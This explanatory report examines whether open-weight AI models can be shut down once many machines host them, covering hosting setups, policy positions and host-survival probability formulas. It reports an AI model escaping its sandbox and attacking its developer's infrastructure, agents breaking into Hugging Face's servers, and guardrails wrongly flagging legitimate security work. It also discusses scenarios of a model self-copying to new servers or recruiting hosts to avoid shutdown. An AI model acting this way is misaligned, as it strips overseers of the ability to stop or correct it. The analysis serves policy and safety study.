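# Availability of Open-Weight AI Models When Their Hosts Are Shut Down

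## Open-weight models, the machines that host them, and what a shutdown stops

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. The weights are the numbers a neural network ends up with after training, usually billions or trillions of them, which the developer saves as a file. Anyone with that file, ordinary software and enough hardware can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. Other developers publish theirs, and *Open-weight models*, a tracker kept by the research group Epoch AI, counts some of these among the most powerful AI systems in the world.

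One company can switch off a closed model, but switching off an open-weight model means stopping every machine that runs it, or at least enough of them. How many is enough depends on what those machines have in common and what the shutdown is meant to achieve.

### What it takes to run a model

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. A language model works on tokens, which are word fragments. To produce one token, the computer turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through the model's layers in a fixed order, combining them with each layer's weights. The last layer produces a score for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

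So inference needs the weights, a program that does this arithmetic, chips with enough fast memory to hold the weights, and electricity. It does not need a connection to the developer. The programs are also easy to obtain. Moonshot AI, a Beijing laboratory, published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and Huawei supported the model on its own chips that same day, using versions of the serving programs vLLM and SGLang, according to *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署，2.8 万亿级 MoE 模型能力再进阶* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

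Anyone may run Kimi K3.1 Pro, but most people don't have enough memory to do so. The model has about 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, or 1.4 terabytes after rounding each weight to four bits. A few hard drives can store that much, but a home computer's graphics card can't hold it.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also shows what changes when weights become public. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model was at first available only through the company's own apps and its API (application programming interface, which lets other people's programs send requests), with the weights promised by 4 November. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* dates the API launch to 23 October. The weights appeared twelve days later on Hugging Face, a site where developers share model files. Until then, Moonshot could have ended all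 public use of the model by turning off its own service, much as Anthropic did in June 2026 when a US government order led it to take two models offline. After 4 November, Moonshot could still close its service, but anyone with the weights and the necessary hardware could keep running the model.

Dawn said in a report on the June order that once a developer has released such files, neither the company nor a government can take them back. That is surely true of the files, but it may not be true of the service.

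Open-source AI requires more than open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the standard definition of open-source AI, and none included the required information about training data. This hardly matters in a shutdown, since nobody needs the training data to run the model.

### The leading open-weight model in December 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the strongest model with public weights in early December 2026, though perhaps not for long. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), compares models on the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts older and newer models on one scale. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, while the best closed model available to the public, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The top American open-weight model, Amazon's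 Ergo, scored 323 two days after its weights were released.

Two newer Chinese models are possible successors, but neither has public weights. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, unveiled M4 on 3 December. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* page gives it 47 points on the firm's other scale, the Intelligence Index, the same score that Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis lists M4 as proprietary, with MiniMax as the only provider. Nobody else can host it until MiniMax publishes the weights, which the company hopes to do within a few weeks, after safety reviews, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026). The other model, Z.ai's GLM-5.4, has neither public weights nor a date for them, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*.

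These delays matter for shutdowns because a single company can still stop a model until its weights are published. Z.ai published the weights of its previous model, GLM-5.3, two weeks after launch, about the same interval as Moonshot's. It says that security hardening has to come before the release of GLM-5.4's weights.

How far open models trail closed ones is less settled. Raschka counts 93 days between 3 December and the day a closed model first reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. Tom's Hardware reports estimates that the Chinese laboratories' lag could grow to nine months. The gap looks wide on the Intelligence Index, at 65 points for Claude Fable 5.2 against 47. By either estimate of the lag, a shutdown of the best open-weight model in late 2026 would target abilities that closed models had already had for some months.

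### Three ways to host one model

A host is a machine, or a group of machines acting as one, that runs a model or part of it. An operator is the person or organisation that controls one or more hosts. If eight servers hold Kimi K3.1 Pro between them and none can produce output without the others, they count as one host. A company with forty such groups is one operator with forty hosts. Hosts and operators are best counted separately because a shutdown order goes to an operator, while a burnt-out power supply takes down a host.

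The simplest arrangement is for many separate hosts to each hold a replica, which is one complete copy of a model or of one part of a divided model. Xataka reports that the financial company Revolut put 2,000 engineers to work with GLM-5.3 on its own servers. If Z.ai closed its service, or if every other company stopped running GLM-5.3, Revolut's engineers could keep using their replica. The public, however, cannot send requests to it.

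Hosts can also split one model among themselves. The layers run in a fixed order, so each host can hold a block of consecutive layers. The host with the first block computes its output and sends it over the network to a host with the next block, and so on until the host with the last block produces a token. This lets people run a model that is far too large for any one of their machines. The arrangement is fragile, because every block needs at least one working replica. If a model has ten blocks and all the hosts of the seventh stop, the other nine cannot produce tokens until somebody loads the seventh again.

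A model divided among several machines need not have anyone in charge. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) describe peer-to-peer networks, in which machines coordinate directly with one another and new ones can join without a central authority's approval. They mainly discuss training, and say that no training protocol was yet fully decentralised. But they think inference could become decentralised too, leaving regulators with no obvious point at which to intervene.

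Most people who use an open-weight model without owning the hardware reach it in a third way, through commercial endpoints behind a router. An endpoint is an address at which a company accepts requests for a model and charges for the answers. A router is a service that picks one of many endpoints for each request. OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, shows that different companies host the same model and that customers can have the router favour speed, price or a balance of the two. OpenRouter's *Uptime Optimization* explains that the router also monitors response times and error rates across all providers and directs traffic accordingly. When one provider returns an error, the router sends the request to the next.

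This makes the service more reliable for customers, who don't notice an outage at one company. But every request now also passes through a new company, the router. If the router went down, the endpoints behind it would keep working, but customers would have to find them and open an account with each one. Some would do this, but presumably many would not bother.

The same model can exist in all three forms at once, so closing every commercial endpoint may not affect the private replicas.

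### What a shutdown might aim to end

A coordinated shutdown is an effort to stop many hosts of one model at the same time. Whether it has worked depends on which of at least three things it was meant to end.

The most ambitious aim of a shutdown is to end file survival, the condition that at least one usable copy of the weights still exists, and its prospects are poor. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) argues that verifiable deletion is an unsolved problem even for a model that its developer never released. Ordinary training leaves many copies across many chips, as well as saved checkpoints, and a state that had erased them all might be unable to prove it to a rival. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at only about a terabyte. Once the public has had weeks to download a file of that size, an attempt to destroy every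 copy will almost certainly fail.

Service availability is the probability that a user can get an answer from the model at a given moment. Stored model files contribute to it only if somebody is running them and accepting requests. The definition does not specify which user, and differences in wording can matter a lot. OpenRouter, for example, publishes two figures. Its "uptime" is the share of the past three days in which at least one provider was responding, and its "availability" is the share of time in which inference was successfully served. If nineteen of twenty equal providers stopped and the twentieth kept running with capacity for a twentieth of the usual traffic, uptime would be 100 per cent even though most users could not get an answer.

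A shutdown has its best chance of working against services that run a model for large numbers of users. Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing weights is not enough to spread a capability widely, because serving a model at that scale takes specialised chips, which typically sit in central clusters and cost more than most actors can pay. Governments can act on those clusters. Barnett instead stresses that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI work) to train and then run on a single cluster of only a few. The two positions seem to agree on the facts and differ only on which hosts matter.

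 A few GPUs are enough for a few users, and whether a few users matter depends on the harm in question.

A shutdown can achieve one aim and fail at another. Suppose thirty companies serve Kimi K3.1 Pro to five million people a day, and a university keeps a replica on one cluster for forty researchers. The governments concerned order the thirty companies to stop, and all of them comply. This ends service at scale, but it doesn't end file survival, because the file is still on the drives of the university and everyone else who downloaded it. Service availability drops to zero for the public and doesn't change for the forty researchers. The order therefore addresses a worry about use by the five million, but not a worry about someone among the forty.

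### Who would order a shutdown, and why

The usual reasons for wanting the option of a shutdown are misuse and loss of control. Kryś and colleagues cite earlier proposals that governments should be able to halt both training and inference if people are misusing a model or if it turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Misuse is the more familiar worry. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. A government facing a wave of such attacks might order companies in its territory to stop serving the model. That would inconvenience casual attackers, but a criminal group with its own cluster could keep running the model, like the forty researchers.

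Loss of control means that a model acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot readily stop it. MiniMax has disclosed a small, contained example. During development, M4 chained several software flaws, escaped its sandbox (the sealed environment in which developers test a model) and attacked the company's infrastructure, according to Mediasat. MiniMax then reduced some of the public model's hacking abilities. Barnett considers a more distant case, in which a released model can obtain computing power and copy its weights to new servers on its own. Cutting service to the public would not stop such a model, and whoever ordered the shutdown would need to reach every running copy.

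An order could also follow from an international agreement. Barnett describes a regime in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing and gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. People could keep using existing models, on the assumption that these are not catastrophically dangerous. If a catastrophically dangerous model did exist, the monitoring would have to cover inference too, including on small clusters able to run the model, and Barnett doubts that this would be practicable. Such a treaty would therefore not automatically shut down Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it would matter for some stronger successor.

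No single authority could order a shutdown everywhere. A government can compel the operators within its reach, but shutting down the others requires cooperation between states. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models as strong as Anthropic's Mythos are considered risky, China will not want them to be open either. That is a guess about Chinese policy, but it matters because the leading open-weight models come from China.

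### What makes hosts independent

Two hosts are independent if learning that one has stopped gives no information about whether the other is still running. Whether they are independent depends on the cause of the shutdown. A replica in Frankfurt and another in Singapore are close to independent for power cuts, but if one company owns both, they are not independent at all when a court orders that company to stop hosting.

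A failure domain is a set of hosts that a single order or fault can take offline together. All the hosts at one cloud company form a failure domain, even if different firms rent them, and so do all the hosts that would crash on the same bug in their serving software. A host usually belongs to several failure domains.

Moonshot's licence lets people use, modify and redistribute Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a company that sells it to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, Metro Libre reports. The large commercial hosts therefore all have a contract with Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, while small hosts do not. Whether Moonshot could use these contracts to stop the large hosts would depend on the terms and on courts in other countries.

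If the thirty companies in the hypothetical case rent all their machines from four cloud companies, four orders are enough to stop all thirty.

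## Three views on whether a widely hosted model can be shut down

If four orders to four cloud companies closed thirty commercial services that host a model, people would disagree about whether the model had been shut down. Some think nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it. Others think governments can still cut off the services through which most people use it. A third group wants such models to stay available and thinks the power to switch them off is more dangerous than leaving them available. Several of the people discussed below hold more than one of these views.

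### Nobody can recall a released model

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that independent experts write for governments, there is no way to roll back every copy of a model once the public can download its weights. The developer of an open-weight model also can't make anyone install a corrected version, whereas a company that hosts a closed model can fix a fault for all its users at once.

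The developer also has no central point from which to observe how people use, adapt or pass on their copies, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes. Developers can embed an identifying signal in a model or its output to help trace modified versions back to their source, but such signals are harder to maintain when users hold the weights.

A widely hosted model may have many copies. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Many of these are presumably repeat downloads by automated systems. But if only one download in a hundred created a lasting new copy, there would still be 30,000 new copies a month.

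Barnett extends the argument from stored files to running models. Even tamper-proof records of a training run would not prove that a developer had deleted a model, because someone could have worked out the weights from physical signals that the chips give off. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. If some copies remain, their holders could run them on a cluster too small for Barnett's proposed treaty to monitor, since a few GPUs can run a frontier model. Barnett concludes that stopping them could become effectively impossible.

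Barnett is even more pessimistic about a model that can copy itself to new servers. One RAND report considers extreme measures against such a model, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground and an attempt to shut down the internet's global infrastructure. Barnett thinks even these might fail, because some data centres are shielded against the pulses. If the developer has shared the weights only with a limited group, the authorities might still be able to stop the weights from spreading further, although they would struggle to verify that nobody had made another copy.

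This argument is about models that Barnett calls catastrophically dangerous, where even a few unmonitored users might be too many. A government that only wanted fewer people to use Kimi K3.1 Pro to attack websites would not need to find every cluster.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reaches a similar conclusion from a survey of real hosts. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, and the internet-scanning company Censys found about 175,000 publicly reachable machines running Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware. They judged that centralised action could not shut these machines down. A security team normally deals with a troublesome machine by identifying its owner, sending a takedown notice and, if necessary, complaining to the hosting provider, which can disable the machine. But many owners are hard to identify, and a home computer often has no provider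 with the contractual power to disable it.

The machines in the survey typically ran models with 14 billion weights or fewer, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so they are weak evidence about the largest models. SentinelLABS also calls the machines fragile because they depend on a few model families, mostly compressed in similar ways, and a single flaw could affect a large share of them at once.

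Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees that developers cannot withdraw released weights, and considers this one reason open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones. He opposes banning American businesses from using open-weight models, but for a different reason. In a statement of late July 2026, he wrote that such a ban would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the people planning them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would rather test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Anthropic sells closed models, and Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but denies that this was ever the goal.

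The blogger Scott Alexander expects governments to act much later than that. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he predicts that they will do little until criminals cause a first disaster with an open-weight model, and will then ban such models in a panic. He finds the delay tolerable because he expects AI to make a biological attack twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective, so the first disaster should be small. If Barnett is right, however, a ban at that point would stop the next release but not the model that caused the disaster.

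### Governments can still cut off large services

Kryś and colleagues accept that open weights make a shutdown harder, but base their argument on the cost of serving many people at once. This is expensive partly because fast memory often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. Even Barnett, who is far more pessimistic about shutdowns, reports that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance.

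Governments could act on those data centres with existing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates control of access by cloud providers as deployable now. A provider can suspend a customer's account, restrict the customer's supply of chips or refuse to run an unlicensed model, and cloud companies already use such controls widely. Off-switches built into chips still need research and development. The main weakness of cloud controls is jurisdictional, since customers can move to a provider in a less regulated country. Providers also cannot control machines on a customer's own premises.

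MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, makes the fullest case for using these controls. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants to ban only the open-weight models that fail a safety assessment. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, gives the usual objection that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop law-abiding companies but not bad actors abroad, who would still download the model.

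MacCarthy answers that bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run the model on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that US law can reach all of these companies. Gun and copyright laws don't stop everyone either, but governments still find them worth having. A ban would push a dangerous model underground, and ordinary companies would avoid it.

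That seems right about the platforms and the cloud companies, but it overstates how much bad actors need them. Someone who downloaded the weights before the ban and owns suitable machines doesn't need either. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the price of those machines probably limits the number of such people more than the law does.

In June 2026, Ethan Mollick argued more narrowly that the United States could stop its own companies from hosting or using such models. This is hard to dispute for law-abiding companies. Amodei objects that those companies were never the problem. His objection is strong when the concern is a small group running a model on its own hardware to plan an attack. It is weaker for casual misuse, because many casual users rely on commercial services that would close.

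MacCarthy considers offshore hosting the real gap in enforcement and proposes closing it by cooperating with China. The United States and China were due to begin talks on AI safety in September 2026. To gain leverage, MacCarthy would have the United States require all models, open and closed, to comply with its safety rules before they can enter its market.

Governments may also lack the legal powers they would need at home. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model, but only at the right chokepoints. *The Law of Stop* (2026) identifies six places where someone could interrupt a running AI agent. No legal instrument in force covers three of them (the servers, the chips and the power supply), and the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would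 not cover them either. A cloud company can cut off a customer whenever its contract allows, but a government might have to pass a new law to force it to.

Kryś and colleagues warn that peer-to-peer networks could undo their argument. When one GPU in a peer-to-peer training run fails, the others can reorganise, continue training and add a replacement, which gets its instructions from them. People were already working on peer-to-peer inference in 2025, but it would threaten the argument only if it could serve millions of people at a reasonable price. The paper also lists some benefits of decentralisation, including that it could keep a few companies from gathering too much power.

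### Availability is worth protecting

Events in June 2026 gave this position much of its force. Khawam recounts that on 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. They stayed off for 18 days, according to *Model Panic*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets.

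In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, accepts that the models' hacking abilities are real but objects mainly to how the government shut the models down. The government had published no threshold that the models had crossed and no technical finding, and it gave nobody a way to contest the order. One decision, made in an evening on verbal evidence, disabled a system that millions of people relied on. Krikorian calls this a single point of failure and wants any future shutdown to come with a stated threshold, written reasons, a means of appeal and independent checks.

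The order also took a tool away from defenders. Mozilla's Firefox team had fixed 271 bugs in a single release with help from an early version of Mythos. Other models had similar abilities, so in Krikorian's view the order gained some time but did not improve safety. All of this concerns closed models. It shows how switching off a model can affect the people who depend on it, but not whether anyone could switch off an open one.

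The R Street Institute argues that customers will not commit to a technology that the U.S. government can turn off. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and, Lawfare reported, marketed it as a model that any enterprise could download and run on its own hardware. R Street adds that shutting down one model may not remove the ability that caused alarm. Two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got results comparable to Mythos's by running several older open-weight models in parallel on the same code. If this holds more generally, a government that shuts down one model will soon have to shut down its substitutes.

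Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with well over a hundred signatories, warns that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but they still want defenders to have models as capable as the attackers'. For example, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate because the guardrails on closed models had wrongly flagged its work as an attack.

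Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or hosting, so they also have a commercial interest. Amodei agrees with much of the letter but doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute.

Critics of kill-switch laws worry about abuse. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute says that officials are far more likely to misuse such a power than to stop an emergency with it. According to the article, a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch failed partly because people feared that it would threaten free speech. Thierer also objects that American law does not govern Chinese systems. A switch could be both too powerful and too weak if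 it worked on every American company and on nobody else.

The engineers who build open inference networks want availability for more everyday reasons. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Framework for Large Language Model Inference*, propose splitting a model's layers among hosts that have no reason to trust one another. They complain that central infrastructure concentrates control and that machines too small to hold a whole model go to waste. Their proposal was a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, and it expired in September 2026. *Parallax* (2025) presents software for the same sort of network. The software assigns layers to volunteers' GPUs based on each GPU's power and the speed of the connections between them.

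Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, propose paying strangers for the use of their idle graphics cards. They say a few providers now decide prices, quotas and which models people can use. The first customers would be people with large batches of undemanding work, such as translation or data labelling, that can run on models small enough for one consumer card. They discuss cost and access, but not government shutdowns.

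*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) does address whether a widely hosted model can be shut down. Long proposes that many participants should train and run a model together and own shares in it. Long works at Pluralis Research, which develops this kind of technology. Long argues that the proposal would weaken a few large companies' hold on AI and reduce the risks overall, but names the "No-Off Problem" as its most significant long-term risk.

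A few people can shut down a model in a data centre by cutting the power. In Long's network, the model keeps running as long as enough participants stay online to support a model of its size, so a shutdown requires participants to withdraw together within a short time. Those who withdrew would give up income, and newcomers would have to turn down the same income. A model that was good at influencing people might also recruit more participants.

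Unlike open-weight models, the networks that Long proposes must prevent anyone from taking the full weights and running them elsewhere, because otherwise shares in a model would be worth nothing. Long leaves the method for later work. If it worked, nobody would have a complete spare copy, and if every host of one part deleted it and left, the remaining hosts could not download it again. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, anyone who has kept the file can start hosting the model.

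### Where the views part

Some of this dispute is about what counts as a successful shutdown. When Barnett and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describe a release as irreversible, they mean that the file will survive, and Barnett adds that somebody will probably be able to run it. MacCarthy, like Kryś and colleagues, is talking about service to large numbers of people. These claims could all be true of Kimi K3.1 Pro at the same time. Krikorian asks who may order a shutdown and on what evidence, which would matter even if every shutdown worked.

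People still disagree about how much harm closing the large services would prevent. Closing them would remove much of the harm if it grows with a model's number of users, as it probably does for routine hacking. But it might achieve very little if one small group could use the model to start a pandemic.

The number of hosts needed depends on the same choice. In Barnett's worst case, one is enough. A company that wants to protect itself against another 12 June may also need only one, if it owns the host and keeps it running. A public service needs enough hosts to carry all its traffic, and Kryś and colleagues doubt that many operators could afford them. Lin and Zhang calculate that if three home computers each hold a replica and each works 90 per cent of the time, at least one will be working 99.9 per cent of the time. But this assumes that the computers fail independently, and a single home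 computer can't serve a million people.

A large part of the dispute is therefore about how independent the hosts are. Lin and Zhang warn that real failures are correlated, and they propose spreading replicas across different power supplies and networks. That helps with a power cut but not with an order to the company that runs the gateway, the service that matches customers with hosts. BeeNet, a live network that they present as an early example, still depends on its operator. Under their plan, the network could survive the loss of any single operator only at the last of four stages, when several operators accept the same records and payment rules.

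SentinelLABS considers open-weight models resilient because their hosts are spread over thousands of networks, while MacCarthy thinks the models could be controlled through a few American cloud companies. They may be considering different hosts, since small models run on many kinds of machines and the largest ones mostly need a data centre.

People also disagree about whether volunteers would stay. Long thinks that unpaid volunteers can't match the large companies' computing power but that paid participants could exceed it. In 2022, Bitcoin mining, which pays participants, used on average about seventy times as much power as 350,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips would at full load. But the specialised machines that mine Bitcoin can't run language models, so the comparison shows how much hardware money can attract and gives little indication of how much of it would suit AI.

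By Lin and Zhang's own figures, payment might not keep every host online. At BeeNet's prices, the owner of a graphics card earns the equivalent of 5.6 cents per million tokens. In their example, the electricity for those tokens costs 7.8 cents if the card handles one request at a time, and 1.9 cents if it handles enough requests together to quadruple its output. Owners therefore make money only when their cards are busy, so a shutdown that scared away customers could also drive out hosts that had received no shutdown order.

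Users may also be unable to trust the operators who remain. A paid host can save money by running a smaller model than the customer asked for. To discourage this, Lin and Zhang propose withholding about a week's earnings, checking a few answers at random and confiscating the money from hosts caught cheating. With their example figures, the scheme works only if checks wrongly accuse honest hosts less than about 1 per cent of the time. It does not protect privacy, because the owner of an ordinary host can read the prompts it receives, so Lin and Zhang would keep sensitive work off such machines. Wang and colleagues assume that some hosts will return false answers, stall or pose as several participants at once.

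Distrust could also help someone who wants to stop a network. Long suggests that if a training network checked contributions only occasionally, outsiders who feared the model could join repeatedly and ruin it by submitting bad work, though this would be expensive. Nearly perfect checks that used few resources would prevent this, and Long thinks that physically disrupting the network's communications might then be the only way to stop it.

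## How many hosts are needed when each is lost independently

If a shutdown removes each host independently of the others, a general formula gives the probability that something is still running afterward. Lin and Zhang's three home computers are a small example. Few real shutdowns work that way, but the independent case provides a baseline for judging shared weak points. Even in this case, the number of hosts needed varies a lot depending on whether people want to keep one host, a public service or only the file.

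### Keeping at least one host

Let p be the probability that a given host is still running after the shutdown. The probability that it has stopped is then 1 − p. If there are n independent hosts, the probability that all of them have stopped is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. In every other case at least one survives, so the probability of having a survivor, A, is:

A = 1 − (1 − p)^n

To find how many hosts give a chosen A, solve for n by taking logarithms:

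n ≥ ln(1 − A) / ln(1 − p)

For A = 99.9 per cent, the numerator is ln(0.001), or about −6.91. If each host has an even chance of surviving, the denominator is −0.693 and the result is 9.97, so ten hosts are enough. If each host has a 10 per cent chance, the result is 65.6, so 66 hosts are needed. At 1 per cent, the result is 687.3, so 688 are needed.

| Chance that each host survives | Hosts for A = 99% | Hosts for A = 99.9% | Hosts for A = 99.99% |
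|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 50% | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| 10% | 44 | 66 | 88 |
| 1% | 459 | 688 | 917 |

If each host survives with probability p = 0.1, raising the chance that at least one survives from 99 to 99.9 per cent takes only 22 more hosts, and reaching 99.99 per cent takes another 22. A more thorough shutdown, which lowers p, is much harder to make up for. When p is small, a 99.9 per cent chance requires roughly 6.9/p hosts, so halving p doubles the number needed.

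The value of p must account for every reason a host might be off. NIST's *Lognormal*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards agency, multiplies the chances of surviving each cause of failure, provided that the causes are also independent of one another. If a home computer is on 90 per cent of the time and a shutdown misses one home computer in five, p is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, and 99.9 per cent availability takes 35 hosts. If the computers were always on, it would take 31.

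Governments can use the same formula to work out how thorough a shutdown must be. In the earlier example, thirty companies serve Kimi K3.1 Pro. If each decides independently whether to obey, an order with a 90 per cent chance of stopping each company leaves a 96 per cent chance that at least one keeps serving the model. If the order has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each company, that figure falls to 26 per cent. To reduce it to 1 per cent, the order would need about a 99.97 per cent chance of stopping each company.

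A campaign to delete stored files has far worse odds. If a popular model has 30,000 lasting copies and the campaign has a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing each, about thirty copies will survive on average. The chance that none survives is about one in ten trillion. That figure depends completely on the copies being lost independently, so it shouldn't be taken literally, but it explains why Barnett and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treat the file's survival as more or less settled.

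So far every host has had the same p. When the probabilities differ, the probability that all hosts stop is the product of their individual probabilities of stopping. A few reliable hosts can therefore matter more than many unreliable ones. One host with a 90 per cent chance of survival contributes about as much as 22 hosts with a 10 per cent chance each. This is a good reason for Lin and Zhang to keep some stable machines in reserve alongside the home computers in their network.

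The average chance of survival can also mislead. If ten hosts each have an independent 10 per cent chance of surviving, the probability that at least one survives is 65 per cent. If nine are certain to stop and one is certain to survive, the average is still 10 per cent, but that probability rises to 100 per cent. Someone who wants to stop every host should therefore worry less about the typical host than about the few that no order can reach.

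A surviving host is also no use to people who can't find it. In *DICOMPUTE*, Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues (2026), who work on XDC Network, a blockchain project, describe a system that would send AI requests to many independently run machines. They apply the same formula to retries. If each attempt fails independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the chance that all of them fail.

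If each of 66 hosts independently has a 10 per cent chance of surviving (p = 0.1), at least one will almost certainly still be running the model. But a user who knows the addresses of only three of these hosts has a 27 per cent chance of getting an answer. A router that tries all 66 can raise that chance to 99.9 per cent, as long as the router itself is still working. With each retry, the new host may have to process a long prompt from the beginning.

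### Keeping enough hosts for the traffic

A public service stays available if at least k hosts survive, where k is the number needed to carry its traffic.

Engineers call this a k-out-of-n system. It works whenever at least k of its n components work (Torrado 2026, *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark*). If k is 1, one working component is enough, and if k equals n, losing any component stops the system.

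The probability that a particular set of j hosts survives and the rest stop is p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j). There are C(n, j) such sets, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. Adding up all the cases in which enough hosts survive gives the binomial formula:

A = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

Suppose a service needs at least ten surviving hosts, each host has a 10 per cent chance of surviving, and the target is again 99.9 per cent. Solving the sum for n takes trial and error, so people often use the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of any number of rare events from their average number alone. Under that distribution, the chance of fewer than ten survivors falls to 0.1 per cent when the average number of survivors is 22.66. At a 10 per cent survival rate, that requires about 227 hosts.

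The exact binomial answer is 220. The Poisson figure is a little high because the Poisson distribution varies slightly more than the real number of survivors. Bien (1969), in *Tables of Component Reliability for Binomial Redundancy Applications*, notes that the approximation holds only under certain conditions on n and p. It is accurate when there are many hosts and each is unlikely to survive. If each host had a 50% chance of surviving, the approximation would give 46 hosts when 38 are enough.

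Ten times the capacity therefore takes 220 hosts instead of 66, a little over three times as many, because the fraction of hosts that survives varies less as the number of hosts grows. If only one host in ten survives on average, a service that needs one survivor must start with 66 hosts to be nearly sure of having it. A service that needs k survivors must start with 22 hosts per survivor when k = 10, about 13 when k = 100, and about 11 when k = 1,000. The number per survivor can't go below ten, since on average ten hosts are needed to leave one.

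Bien, of NASA's Lewis Research Center, worked on a similar problem with spacecraft radiators made of several hundred sealed chambers. A meteoroid puncture would make a chamber useless, but the radiator could lose some chambers and still get rid of enough heat. For a 99 per cent chance that at least 80 per cent of the chambers survived, each chamber needed a survival probability of 95.2 per cent if there were ten, 87.6 per cent if there were a hundred, and 82.8 per cent if there were a thousand.

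As the number of hosts grows, the survival probability each one needs gets closer to 80 per cent, the share that has to survive. The same pattern holds for large services. For example, a service might have a thousand equal hosts and need a hundred of them to carry its full traffic. If each host has a 13 per cent chance of surviving, the probability that enough survive is about 99.8 per cent. If each has a 7 per cent chance, that probability is well under 0.1 per cent, although about seventy hosts will still be running.

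We can learn little about a large service's availability from its number of hosts unless we also know how much spare capacity it has. A service that uses 70 per cent of its hosts at busy times can't lose more than 30 per cent without turning people away or slowing down. This supports the view of MacCarthy, and of Kryś and colleagues, that governments can cut off use at scale without finding every machine. Once a shutdown has removed the spare capacity, some users will notice, and each further host it stops reduces the capacity that is left.

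If ten hosts are required and only nine survive, the formula counts this as a complete failure, even though nine hosts could serve nine tenths of the users, or all of them more slowly. The average share of capacity left is p, however many hosts there are. This may be a more useful number than A for a government that wants to reduce use.

The formula also assumes equal hosts. NIST gives a version for components with different survival probabilities, which adds up the probabilities of every combination that contains enough survivors. A system of only four components, of which at least two must work, has eleven such combinations. If hosts also differ in capacity, the calculation has to add up the traffic each combination could carry instead of counting survivors, because one large company can carry more than a hundred small ones.

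### Splitting the model into blocks

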